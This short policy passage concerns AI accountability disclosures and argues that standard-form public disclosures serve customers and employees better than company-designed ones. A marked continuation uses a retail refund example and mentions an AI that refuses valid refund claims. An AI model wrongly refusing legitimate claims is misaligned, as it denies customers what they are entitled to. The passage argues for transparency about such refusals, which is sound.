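These arrangements are a good answer to a company that wants to keep auditors out. They are less helpful to customers and employees, who depend on what the company agrees to publish. NTIA considers regular disclosures in a standard form more useful than those a company designs for itself.

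A cap on refunds per customer protects the retailer better than keeping the refund limit secret. A thief who reads "up to £100" will claim £99, but could also discover the limit by trying a few claims. The retailer can reasonably keep its fraud checks confidential, but it has no such reason to hide that an AI decides refund claims, how often the AI refuses valid ones, or how to reach a person.
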